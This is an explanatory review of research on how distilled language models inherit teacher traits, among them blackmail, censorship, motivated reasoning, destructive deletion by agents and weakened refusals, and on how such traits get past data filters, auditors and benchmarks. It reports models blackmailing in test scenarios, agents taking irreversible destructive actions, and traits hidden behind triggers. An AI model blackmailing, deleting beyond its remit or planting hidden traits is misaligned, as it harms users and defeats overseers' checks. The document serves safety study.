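The student was the base version of Gemini 3 Flash, before Google fine-tuned it into an assistant. The team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and built four training sets with the same prompts but different answers. One set kept the original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, each wrote the answers for one of the other three. The team also ran the three tests directly on these teachers and on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which wrote no training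 answers.

If students trained from the same base model on the same prompts differ, the difference should come from the answers. If they all show a trait, it more likely comes from the base model or the prompts.

Whether a student showed date confusion and blackmail depended on which answers it was trained on. Both appeared in the student that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro and not in the one that learned from Olmo's data. The students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score higher where their teachers did. The scores matched only roughly, though. Students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, so a developer couldn't treat a teacher's measured blackmail rate as an upper limit for the student.

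The student's distress score fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Google's, and which model had written the answers made little difference. The base model also seems to matter, since Gemini's base model had a clearly higher distress score than Olmo's after training on the same Olmo data. Google DeepMind did not establish the cause. A model trained on Google's prompts may not learn how to respond to repeated criticism, or some of the prompts may provoke frustrated answers that the student then learns.

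Olmo's clean record on blackmail is weak evidence that it would decline to blackmail, because the finished model almost never noticed the opportunity. The Gemini student trained on Olmo data is a better comparison. It noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Gemini students, and when it did notice, it was the least likely to use it. The Olmo data therefore seems to have changed how that student tends to act, not only what it can work out.

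### Replacing answers works, deleting them doesn't

The team next paired each prompt at random with either Gemini's answer or the one from Olmo's data. Date confusion rose almost linearly with Gemini's share of the answers. The blackmail results were noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini answers was enough to produce blackmail.

Random mixing doesn't show which answers matter, so the team also selected prompts by content. For date confusion, it picked the 734 prompts where either source's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it picked the 540 where either answer involved role-play. It then trained four students for each selection:

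| Selected prompts (5 to 7%) | All other prompts | Does the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | No |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |

Google DeepMind calls these small sets both sufficient and necessary for the trait. They are necessary only in a special sense, because the trait survives in the bottom row, where Gemini's answers to the selected prompts are removed. The trait disappears when another teacher's answers replace Gemini's. A student trained without role-play examples extrapolates from the other 9,460 answers, all of them Gemini's, when it is given a role-play prompt, but it doesn't need to if it has 540 role-play examples from another teacher.

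If many different subsets of the training data can each produce a trait, removing any one of them changes nothing. This is a problem for the usual filter, which only deletes examples. It also explains why some methods of tracing behaviour back to training data can miss the source, since they typically estimate what would happen if a few examples were removed.

Blackmail passed to the student much more easily than date confusion did. Only the selection by date changed date confusion by more than its share of the data would predict, while almost every selection changed the blackmail rate. One selection contained only 89 prompts, under 1% of the total. They came from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for training safety filters, and at least one of the two sources had refused each prompt. Putting Gemini's answers to these prompts into otherwise Olmo-written data raised the student's blackmail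 rate, even though refusals are not what a blackmail filter is meant to remove.

Google DeepMind thinks that Gemini often blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, and that the student inherits this tendency. This explanation is plausible and fits the role-play result well, but it fits the refusals less obviously.

### Which explanations survive

Google DeepMind began with seven possible explanations for why filtering failed. The experiments don't show which is correct, but they make several unlikely in the cases of blackmail and date confusion.

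| Explanation | After the experiments |
|---|---|
| Mild cases of the trait get past the filter, and the student generalises from them to stronger ones | Open |
| Subliminal transfer: the trait passes through data that shows no sign of it, between models with the same starting weights | Less likely, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had different starting weights |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and behaves as pretraining text describes Gemini | Less likely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
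| The student infers what sort of assistant would write such answers, and that sort of assistant also has the trait | Open, with mild support from the random mixing |
| The prompts don't cover the test situation, so the base model's own tendencies take over | Unlikely, because the same prompts with other answers gave a different result |
| The choice of prompts teaches odd behaviour, whoever answers them | Unlikely, for the same reason |
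| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever data follows | Unlikely, because other answers removed it |

For distress, the explanations based on prompts and on the base model remain live.

The two leading explanations have different consequences for a developer. If the trait passes through mild cases that the filter misses, a stricter filter should eventually work. If the student infers a whole character from the teacher's answers, any large enough sample of those answers may carry the trait, and a filter strict enough to stop it would leave little to train on. The smooth rise of date confusion in the random mixtures fits either explanation.

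### The same experiment with open models

An independent follow-up, also informal, tried to reproduce these results using open models, LoRA training and 20,000 prompts like those in Olmo's data. The teacher for blackmail was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails nearly every time when the scenario gives it a goal that conflicts with the company's. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, an already finished chat model.

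| Nemotron student | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Before distillation | 4.7% |
| All answers from Gemma | 25.8% |
| 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same 844 prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

Deleting about 4% of the data did not reduce the effect, but replacing that data removed most of it, as in Google DeepMind's experiment. After the replacement, the blackmail rate was still higher than Qwen3.5-9B's own rate of 2% of runs.

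The follow-up's results on distress are harder to reconcile with Google DeepMind's finding that the teacher hardly mattered. Gemma 3 27B, one of the most distressed models known, taught the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. After the filter removed all 1,011 examples with any trace of negative emotion, the student's average distress score was still 0.68 out of 10. A wider filter removed nearly twice as many examples but lowered the score only to 0.63. These scores are low and come mostly from mild expressions, but they were higher than those of a student taught by a calmer Llama model, so the teacher did matter here. Gemma 3 27B may be an extreme enough teacher for the effect to show.

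The same setup directly tested whether a student behaves like Gemma because it has learned that it *is* Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or a related name stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but it remained just as distressed.

For political censorship, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which actively denied about 44% of documented facts in questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The student, the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, denied about 1%. The student was then trained on Qwen's answers to general prompts. Only 4 of the 20,000 examples touched on sensitive Chinese topics, and these were removed before training. After training, the student denied about 35%.

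Adding 660 questions about China could raise or lower the rate at which the student denied facts. It denied 48% of them when trained on Qwen's answers to those questions, and about 5% when trained on answers from the more honest Gemma 3 27B. A developer who knows about a trait can therefore suppress much of it by supplying better answers on the right prompts. Finding those prompts is harder. They are obvious for censorship, but few people would have guessed that a model that blackmails needed better answers to role-play prompts.

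Date confusion has the weakest outside support. The follow-up found no sign of it in 64 summaries from each of eleven Google models, including Gemini 3 Flash, which reportedly has it. A sample that small can miss a rare trait (a model that expressed doubt in 4.6% of summaries would still show none in 64 about one time in twenty), so the test was probably too weak to count against the original finding. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post found date disbelief in two Gemma models, but not much more than in a Qwen model, and asked the team to publish its prompts.

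### Habits of reasoning

A student may pick up the bad habits of reinforcement learning even if only its teacher went through it. DeepSeek, for example, used only fine-tuning to make R1's students. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, November 2026) suggests that this doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, which means settling on a conclusion and then finding justifications for it. The teacher in the study was a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles over guaranteed outcomes and sometimes rationalised its choices.

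Koghuashvili trained six Qwen3.5-9B students on both reasoning and final answers. Three learned from the altered teacher. The other three learned from the original Qwen3.5-9B as a control, because training on dilemmas might change a student's behaviour regardless of which teacher answered them. Each teacher supplied three datasets: one of dilemmas where either option was allowed, one of dilemmas where a rule required the guaranteed option, and one that was 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule.

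The students of the altered teacher became motivated reasoners too. The habit also passed to Gemma 4 12B and to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is itself a student of R1, so the transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to come from the same model family.

The preference for gambles could pass to the student even through dilemmas where either option was allowed. Those examples break no rules, so a filter for violations would not remove them. They still contain the preference and the arguments for it, and the student apparently carries both over to situations where a rule forbids the gamble. This resembles the role-play result, where harmful behaviour also came from examples that were harmless on their own.

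### A student that did not inherit its teacher's censorship

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to financial reasoning problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a Chinese model that refuses to answer many questions about Chinese politics or softens its answers. When the researchers tested the student on those subjects, they found it had not become more evasive.

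Their test is carefully built. Each sensitive question has a matched control about another country, so that the famine of the Great Leap Forward goes with the Holodomor in Soviet Ukraine, and Tiananmen with the Gwangju massacre in South Korea. Four models from four American companies score every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. If $s_i$ is the score on the sensitive question in pair $i$ and $c_i$ the score on its control, the matched gap over $n$ pairs is

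$$G = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - c_i)$$

The gap is near zero for a model that answers all difficult questions badly and large for one that avoids only difficult questions about China. Yu and colleagues ran the teacher from its downloaded weights, so a hosting company's filters could not have affected its answers. The table covers the 76 pairs on core political subjects, except for a few invalid ones.

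| Model | Matched gap | Pairs with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | +45.5 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | +0.4 | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected answers | +0.3 | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on DeepSeek's answers | −1.4 | 49% |

The student is indistinguishable from the model it started from. Its 49% is based on 73 valid pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The student could have inherited the teacher's habit slightly, but not to anything close to the teacher's 87%. Another 76 pairs cover politically significant economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at village banks in Henan, which might matter more to a bank using the model. Across all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32.0 points, while the gaps for the three versions of GPT-OSS ranged from 2.6 to 3.9, with DeepSeek's student the lowest.

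The authors work for CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models and so has a commercial interest in this result. CTGT published its questions, scoring code and data, but not everything an outsider would need to repeat the study. In a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News, its founder, cgorlla, mentioned open weights only for a smaller model with 20 billion parameters, but the central claim is about the 120-billion-parameter model.

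Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes the experiment accurately, but its headline goes further than the study by suggesting that CTGT removed censorship from a model. DeepSeek V4 Flash is as censored as before, and GPT-OSS was never censored in this way.

### What could reconcile the results

Censorship passed from Qwen to Llama through data with almost no mention of China, but it didn't pass from DeepSeek to GPT-OSS. The two experiments differ in several ways, so any explanation for the different results is partly guesswork.

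The most important difference is probably the breadth of the prompts. Olmo's prompts cover the general work of an assistant, including role-play and requests that a model should refuse. A teacher's answer to a financial calculation rarely shows how it treats contested history or official claims. The 89 WildGuardMix prompts suggest that a few revealing answers can be enough to matter, but a dataset of financial reasoning may not contain even a few.

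How often a trait appears in the teacher's answers seems to matter less than one might expect. More examples do strengthen the trait, as the 660 extra China questions did, but 4 sensitive examples in 20,000 can hardly explain why a student denies a third of the facts. The student must have learned from something related, perhaps from how Qwen handles politics in general, though nobody has yet shown this.

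It may also matter whether the student starts as a base model or a finished one. A base model hasn't yet learned to behave as an assistant, so it has to learn all of that behavior from the teacher's answers. GPT-OSS had already learned to discuss political subjects openly, and nothing in the finance data trained it to do otherwise. But the other experiments don't support a general rule that finished models are safe from picking up a teacher's habits. Nemotron, a finished chat model, picked up blackmail, while the blackmail rate of the base version of Qwen3.5-9B stayed at 0 to 1% after training on Gemma's answers. All three kinds of student in Koghuashvili's study were also finished models.

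Teachers also differ in how strongly they pass on their habits. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that a base model fine-tuned on answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 called itself Claude in 52.8% of samples, compared with 2.8% after fine-tuning on human-written answers. Answers from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5 had little such effect. A name is a much simpler trait than censorship, but the result suggests that findings from one teacher may not apply to others.

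Another possibility is that the training may not have pulled GPT-OSS far towards DeepSeek in any respect. In CTGT's own control, GPT-OSS improved just as much at financial reasoning when it trained on its own corrected answers as when it trained on DeepSeek's, which suggests that it needed little from DeepSeek to gain the skill. A small shift towards DeepSeek would suit a developer who wants only the skill, but it would make the study a weaker test of what happens when a teacher has a lot to teach.

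Two more training runs would help separate these explanations. One would train GPT-OSS on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to broad prompts like Olmo's. If censorship then appeared, the narrowness of the finance data would probably explain CTGT's result. The other would train a base model on the finance answers alone. If censorship appeared there, GPT-OSS's earlier training would be the better explanation. With a small enough student, neither run would need a large budget, since generating the data and training one student in the follow-up's distress experiment cost about $33.

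## Whether traits can pass through data that shows no sign of them

Blackmail and censorship passed from teachers to students even after a filter removed the examples most likely to show them. But the remaining answers were ordinary prose, so they may have contained hints that the filter missed. Lists of numbers leave much less room for hints, yet Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that traits can pass through those as well. They named the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

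In one experiment, a "teacher" copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that favoured owls generated only numbers, and researchers trained a second copy, the "student", on them. According to Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, the student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Students of a misaligned teacher encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

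### A favourite animal in a list of numbers

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An instruction tells the teacher model that it loves owls. The teacher then continues short lists such as 192, 437, 362 with up to ten more numbers, and a program discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers. The remaining replies don't mention owls, so a filter for owls would remove none of them. The student starts from the same model as the teacher, trains on these replies without seeing the instruction, and then answers questions about its favourite animal.

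The effect is much weaker when the teacher and student don't share a base model. Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same one million number sequences, generated by a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. The student that started from Llama-3.1-8B named it in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

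Traits cross between model families more easily when the teacher writes prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher that likes, for example, Catholicism answers everyday instructions, and a filter and a model judge remove answers that refer to it. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of a sample of these answers but only 2% of the others. After Gemini had filtered a fresh set of answers, students trained on what remained named Catholicism about half as often. So when a trait reaches a student with different starting weights, as in Google DeepMind's Gemini experiments, overlooked hints are a more likely explanation than a signal no reader could find.

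### Why a shared starting point matters

A small network that classifies handwritten digits shows the effect in its simplest form. The teacher has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs that its training ignores. A student with the same initial weights is trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student learns to classify digits even though it was never trained on images of them.

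A short argument explains how this can happen. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + D$, where $D$ is a small change that includes the trait. Write $f(\theta)$ for a model's outputs on the training prompts. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that records how much each output moves when each weight moves slightly, so

$$f(\theta_0 + D) \approx f(\theta_0) + JD$$

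The student starts at $\theta_0$ and tries to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its first training step, with step size $\eta$, is

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top \left( f(\theta_0 + D) - f(\theta_0) \right) \approx \eta\, J^\top J D$$

Its inner product with the teacher's change, which is positive when the two point in broadly the same direction, is

$$D \cdot \Delta \approx \eta\, D^\top J^\top J D = \eta\, \lVert JD \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

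A squared length can't be negative, so copying the teacher's outputs never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's overall change. This is true whatever the prompts are about. If the weights that changed the teacher's numbers also affect how it talks about owls, the student can pick up both changes.

The guarantee covers $D$ as a whole, so it doesn't ensure that every trait within $D$ grows. For example, a model might have two weights and one output, with $D = (1, 1)$ and a trait that depends only on the second weight. If $J = (1, 0.5)$, the step is proportional to $(1.5, 0.75)$ and the trait grows. If $J = (1, -0.5)$, the step is proportional to $(0.5, -0.25)$, so the trait shrinks even though the step's inner product with $D$ is still positive. The trait can't shrink this way when the teacher got $D$ from a single training step on the trait itself, because $D$ then points in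 the direction that increases the trait fastest.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points to further limits. The argument covers only the first step, close to the shared starting point, and requires that the teacher's change show up in its outputs (if $JD = 0$, the student learns nothing). A larger change makes the signal clearer at first, but past some point the student recovers less of it. Real training takes thousands of steps, and Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that in the digit experiment the two directions stayed weakly aligned throughout training and that this alignment helped cause the transfer. This is encouraging for the theory, but a digit classifier is very different from a language model.

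The argument no longer holds if the student and teacher start from different models. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, and its training step corrects all of these differences at once. If the models differ in size, their weights don't correspond, so the inner product has no meaning.

The argument also has a gap. An instruction to love owls doesn't change the teacher's weights, so $D$ is zero in most of the number experiments. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a way to fill this gap in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts largely like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, almost nothing passed to the student. Adding the vector without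 the instruction was enough to produce the trait. The vector's effect on numbers is specific to one model, which would explain why another model can't use it.

Blank and colleagues also claim that this predicts which traits will transfer. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector for rabbits or frogs never made the model prefer them, and its students didn't learn to prefer them either. But Feng and colleagues later got both preferences to transfer strongly on the same model by changing the training settings, so a trait's failure to transfer in one experiment doesn't show that it is safe. Feng and colleagues used a different measure, though, counting mentions in everyday answers instead of asking for a favourite.

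### An agent that learns to delete

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested a tendency to delete things, which is a more serious trait than a harmless liking for owls. The paper studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools.

The teacher was a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer, such as an account that posts spam. It then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or writing reports. A filter with 25 patterns, such as "delet", "purg", "clean" and "trash", discarded any plan that contained a match or named a destructive tool. The student, a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B, trained only on the remaining plans. One trace of deletion remained because the list of available tools in each prompt still included the destructive ones.

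The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the agent could delete but could also archive, suspend or flag. Dang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times and tested each student five times on every task. They scored the first action that did more than gather information. In a second test, the agent had working tools and up to eight turns to investigate and act.

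One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Destructive first, one turn | Destructive first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
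| Random-task control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The random-task control shows that much of the one-turn result is unrelated to deletion. Training on short plans teaches an agent to act immediately, and sometimes that action is destructive. When agents could investigate first, this side effect nearly disappeared, but the deleting teacher's student still began with a destructive action about five times as often as either control.

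Dang and colleagues measure the trait against the format-matched control. That control's teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions and passed the preference on to its student, so the control isn't neutral. On tasks that required deletion, the student chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The random-task control is the fairer comparison. It gives almost the same gap in the test with working tools, so the main finding holds.

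The averages hide very large differences between runs. The table below lists the one-turn results of each of the three runs for every pair of models.

| Teacher and student | Before | Three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama 8B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3B to Llama 8B | 1.2% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% | 16.0% |
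| Llama 3B to Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama 8B to Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% | 25.5% |

Three of the fifteen students ended below their own starting rate. When the teacher and student were different models, the students' rates rose by 9 to 15 points, but the random-task control also rose by 15 points without a deleting teacher, so these increases are weaker evidence than they seem. With working tools, the 3B student of the 8B teacher ended 40.9% of its episodes in destruction, up from 25.0%, but it had no control student of its own size. Transfer between copies of the same model is well supported, including in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but transfer from Llama to Qwen remains uncertain.

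Dang and colleagues tried the same idea with shell commands, using a teacher that always used one command to change file permissions. Four of five students showed some preference for that command, but the test had only 20 tasks. On TerminalBench, a set of realistic shell tasks, a student whose teacher opened files to everyone did so first in 2 of 26 cases, which could be chance.

### What the filter and the auditor missed

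Because keyword filters are crude, Dang and colleagues added a second check. They gave the filtered plans to another model, Qwen2.5-14B, and told it to flag anything that hinted at disposing of a resource, including doubtful cases. The model had passed a trial with eight examples. It found only one plan to remove, a proposed cleanup with a purging tool, which the keyword filter had missed. The students' average rate then rose from 35.5% to 41.8%. All of the rise came from one student, whose rate went from 8.8% to 27.8% after one example was removed from its training data, and auditors can do little about a process that unstable.

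A simple classifier, unlike the auditor, could often tell the deleting teacher's plans from those of the format-matched control by phrasing alone. It scored 0.85 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The data therefore does contain a sign of its origin, but a reader looking for destruction would not recognise it. If anything, the deleting teacher's surviving plans used milder tools than the control's, so a student that copied the visible choices would have become more cautious.

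The filter may also have passed on some of the signal. In three runs it kept 64, 127 and 245 plans, and the students chose destruction less often as it kept more, at 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8% of the time. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, show that selection alone can shift a trait. Using random numbers and no teacher, they changed a model's favourite animal by choosing which numbers it should not learn from. Their choices were deliberate, however, while a keyword filter isn't designed to shift a trait. The pattern in the three runs may also have another cause, since a strongly biased teacher writes more plans that the filter removes. In the 14B and 32B models, the trait still passed even though the filter kept most of the data, so heavy selection can't fully explain the effect.

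Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the change, because the student scored within three points of the original model on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. When the prompt explicitly forbade destruction, nearly every group of students broke the rule in 0% to 3% of trials. The change appeared only when the agent had to use its own judgement.

### Teachers with weakened refusals

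In June 2026, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues tested whether a weakened tendency to refuse can pass to students through answers to harmless prompts (*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*). They weakened refusal in two models by subtracting the direction in their activations that drives it, at several strengths. Each weakened teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and students that started from the same model as their teacher trained on those answers. A control student trained on the unweakened teacher's answers. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests.

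| Strength of the change | Llama-2-7B teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5-7B teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

Konig and colleagues summarise each case with a transfer ratio, the student's increase over the control student divided by the teacher's increase over its unweakened self:

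$$\tau = \frac{\text{student} - \text{control student}}{\text{teacher} - \text{unweakened teacher}}$$

For Qwen at the greatest strength, this ratio is $(60 - 6)/(92 - 4)$, or 0.61, while for Llama-2 it is 0.32. Llama-2's students stayed safe until their teacher had lost almost all of its refusals, whereas Qwen's students became steadily less safe.

Harmless training data can reduce a model's refusals whoever wrote it, but the control students, at 2% and 6%, show that this accounts for very little of the damage. It's less clear that the damage comes from lost refusals in particular. Konig and colleagues didn't test a teacher weakened in a random direction, so part of the harm might come from training on the output of any disturbed model. At the greatest strength, 19% of Llama-2's own answers to the harmful requests were degenerate. With 100 test prompts, small differences such as 12% against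 6% could easily be noise.

A ratio below 1 is somewhat reassuring for someone who wants to reuse a teacher's test results, since the students in these experiments were safer than their weakened teachers. But the ratio depends on the model, so someone evaluating a new model can't look it up.

### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the whole effect is fragile. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, using LoRA add-ons of different ranks. Training used Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that states the model's identity. The table shows how often the students' answers named the cat, compared with 9.5% before training.

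| System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training ("You are Qwen…") | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.2% |
| None | 2.8% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The effect was strongest at an intermediate adapter rank and disappeared when all of the model's weights were trained instead. It also disappeared when the test used a different system prompt. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the original prompt. They found that activating the adapter only at that word recovered most of the preference.

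Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about rank, because Nief and colleagues used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, and low ranks need a much larger one. With a suitable rate for each, the peak disappears and the lowest rank transfers the preference most. On 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, full training and every rank of LoRA transferred the preference strongly, though some animals needed up to a million. LoRA therefore isn't the cause of the effect, although it makes the effect appear with less data.

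Feng and colleagues think that any restriction on training favours simple changes to the model, and that a liking for cats is a simple change. As evidence, they report that when they added a penalty on large weights at rank 128, the student went from never naming the cat to naming it 78% of the time. A developer might have expected such a penalty to protect the student from picking up the trait.

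Their figures are closer to a worst case than to normal practice, because they picked the learning rate at which each student showed the trait most strongly. When they chose it by how well the student predicted new sequences, as a developer might, the owl and dog traits hardly transferred at any rank. Other researchers still disagree about whether full training with little data transfers traits. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that full training on 10,000 examples transfers a trait under plain gradient descent but not under AdamW, the training algorithm Nief and colleagues used. Blank and colleagues found that the trait transferred only with LoRA.

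The objection about system prompts stands. Feng and colleagues tested their student models with the same default prompt used in training, so their results don't address it.

### Do the agent results survive?

Dang and colleagues used LoRA throughout, at rank 16 and only on the attention layers in the deletion experiments. Konig and colleagues used a variant of LoRA, also at rank 16. Neither group tried full training. LoRA can't explain why the students of deleting teachers did so much worse than the control students, which were trained the same way and mostly behaved safely. But it may well explain why so few examples were enough. If full training needs far more data to pass on a trait, as it does when the data consists of numbers, a fully trained student might learn little from 64 to 245 plans.

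The agent result is more surprising because deletion transferred most strongly in Llama-3.1-8B, a model in which Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer through numbers. Either a teacher with changed weights leaves a stronger signal than one given an instruction, or plans in plain English carry something that numbers can't. The classifier's success favours the second explanation, but no experiment has distinguished between the two.

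The dependence on prompts is harder to dismiss, because Dang and colleagues didn't test whether the tendency to delete persists under a different system prompt. Their shell experiment comes closest. Its students had different tools at test time than in training and still showed the bias, though on very few tasks.

So the LoRA objection doesn't invalidate the agent results, but they apply to LoRA students tested in a setting much like their training. This is not a narrow case, since Nief and colleagues themselves note that LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services.

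### What a tester has to record

An evaluator should first record the exact model from which the teacher and the student each started. R1 and its published students started from different models, so a hidden signal of this kind should be weak between them, and other explanations for the students' lost refusals are likelier. The risk is greater when a company distils one version of its own model into another, because both may have started from the same model.

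Whether a trait passes to a student depends on the training method as well as the data. The same number sequences produced one student that named the cat 3% of the time and another that named it 87% of the time, so finding no trait in one student doesn't show that the dataset can't pass it on. The record should include the training algorithm, the learning rate, the LoRA rank, the number of distinct examples and whether training changed all of the weights. It should also include how many students the tester trained, since a single run of the deletion experiment could have given 8.8% or 59.8%.

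The record should also include the system prompt, and the test should cover more than one. The training prompt doesn't always bring out a trait most strongly. When Nief and colleagues moved the sentence about Qwen from the system prompt to the user's message, the share of answers naming owls from one owl student rose from 10.9% to 46.0%. A rare trigger could also hide a trait from any normal test. Feng and colleagues passed on a habit of answering in French whenever a question contained a woman's name, and the students hardly ever did so otherwise. Dang and colleagues failed to pass on deletion tied to a trigger phrase, but their teacher had learned it only weakly.

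The wording of a question can also hide a trait. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned their teacher's animal in everyday answers. Some of Nief and colleagues' students preferred wolverines when their teacher preferred wolves. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that hated owls never named the owl as their favourite, although training had made that answer more likely.

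Testers of agents should note which actions were available, because this can affect how large the difference between two models appears. When Dang and colleagues offered only one harmless alternative to deletion, the original model chose deletion 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%. With five alternatives, the rates were 9.2% and 49.9%.

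## Whether a teacher's capability tests set a limit for the student

The harm an inherited trait can do depends on the student's capabilities. Developers often assume that a student can be no more dangerous than its teacher, since it learned from nothing else. On that view, if a teacher fails every test of writing working exploits, for example, none of its students need to be tested for that ability. This would save much testing, because companies routinely distil their own models. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gives the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

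### When imitation sets a ceiling

In pure distillation, the student learns only from the teacher. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) sums up the consequence as "whatever my teacher could not do, I will not do". Its method also lets a developer mix imitation with learning from correct answers, and this limit applies only when imitation gets all the weight.

Suppose that teacher and student are both very simple models, which score an input by multiplying its $d$ features by $d$ weights and adding up the results. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly once it has at least $d$ training examples. With fewer, it finds the best approximation that those examples allow. The teacher's answers are correct by definition in this setting, so the student cannot do better than the teacher.

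*Learning Beyond Full Imitation* (2026) deals with a student that is already ahead. Let $y$ be the correct answer, $p$ the student's probabilities and $t$ the teacher's, and let $M_j = \log(p_y/p_j)$ be the margin by which the student prefers the correct answer to a wrong answer $j$. Written in terms of these margins, the KL divergence between teacher and student has the slope

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, p)}{\partial M_j} = t_j - p_j$$

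If the teacher gives a wrong answer more probability than the student does, widening the student's margin between the correct answer and that wrong one increases the imitation loss. Suppose the teacher gives the correct answer 60% and two wrong ones 30% and 10%, while the student gives them 80%, 15% and 5%. The divergence is 0.10 nats. If the student improves to 90%, 7.5% and 2.5%, the divergence rises to 0.31, so training pushes the student back towards 60%. Pure imitation therefore limits a student as well as improving it, at least on the kinds of prompt in the training data.

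In practice, students do not copy their teachers exactly. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found large differences between students and teachers even when the student had the capacity to match its teacher perfectly. They also found that a closer match did not always make a better student. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) cites an experiment in which a smaller student outperformed its teacher after being trained to match it on more data.

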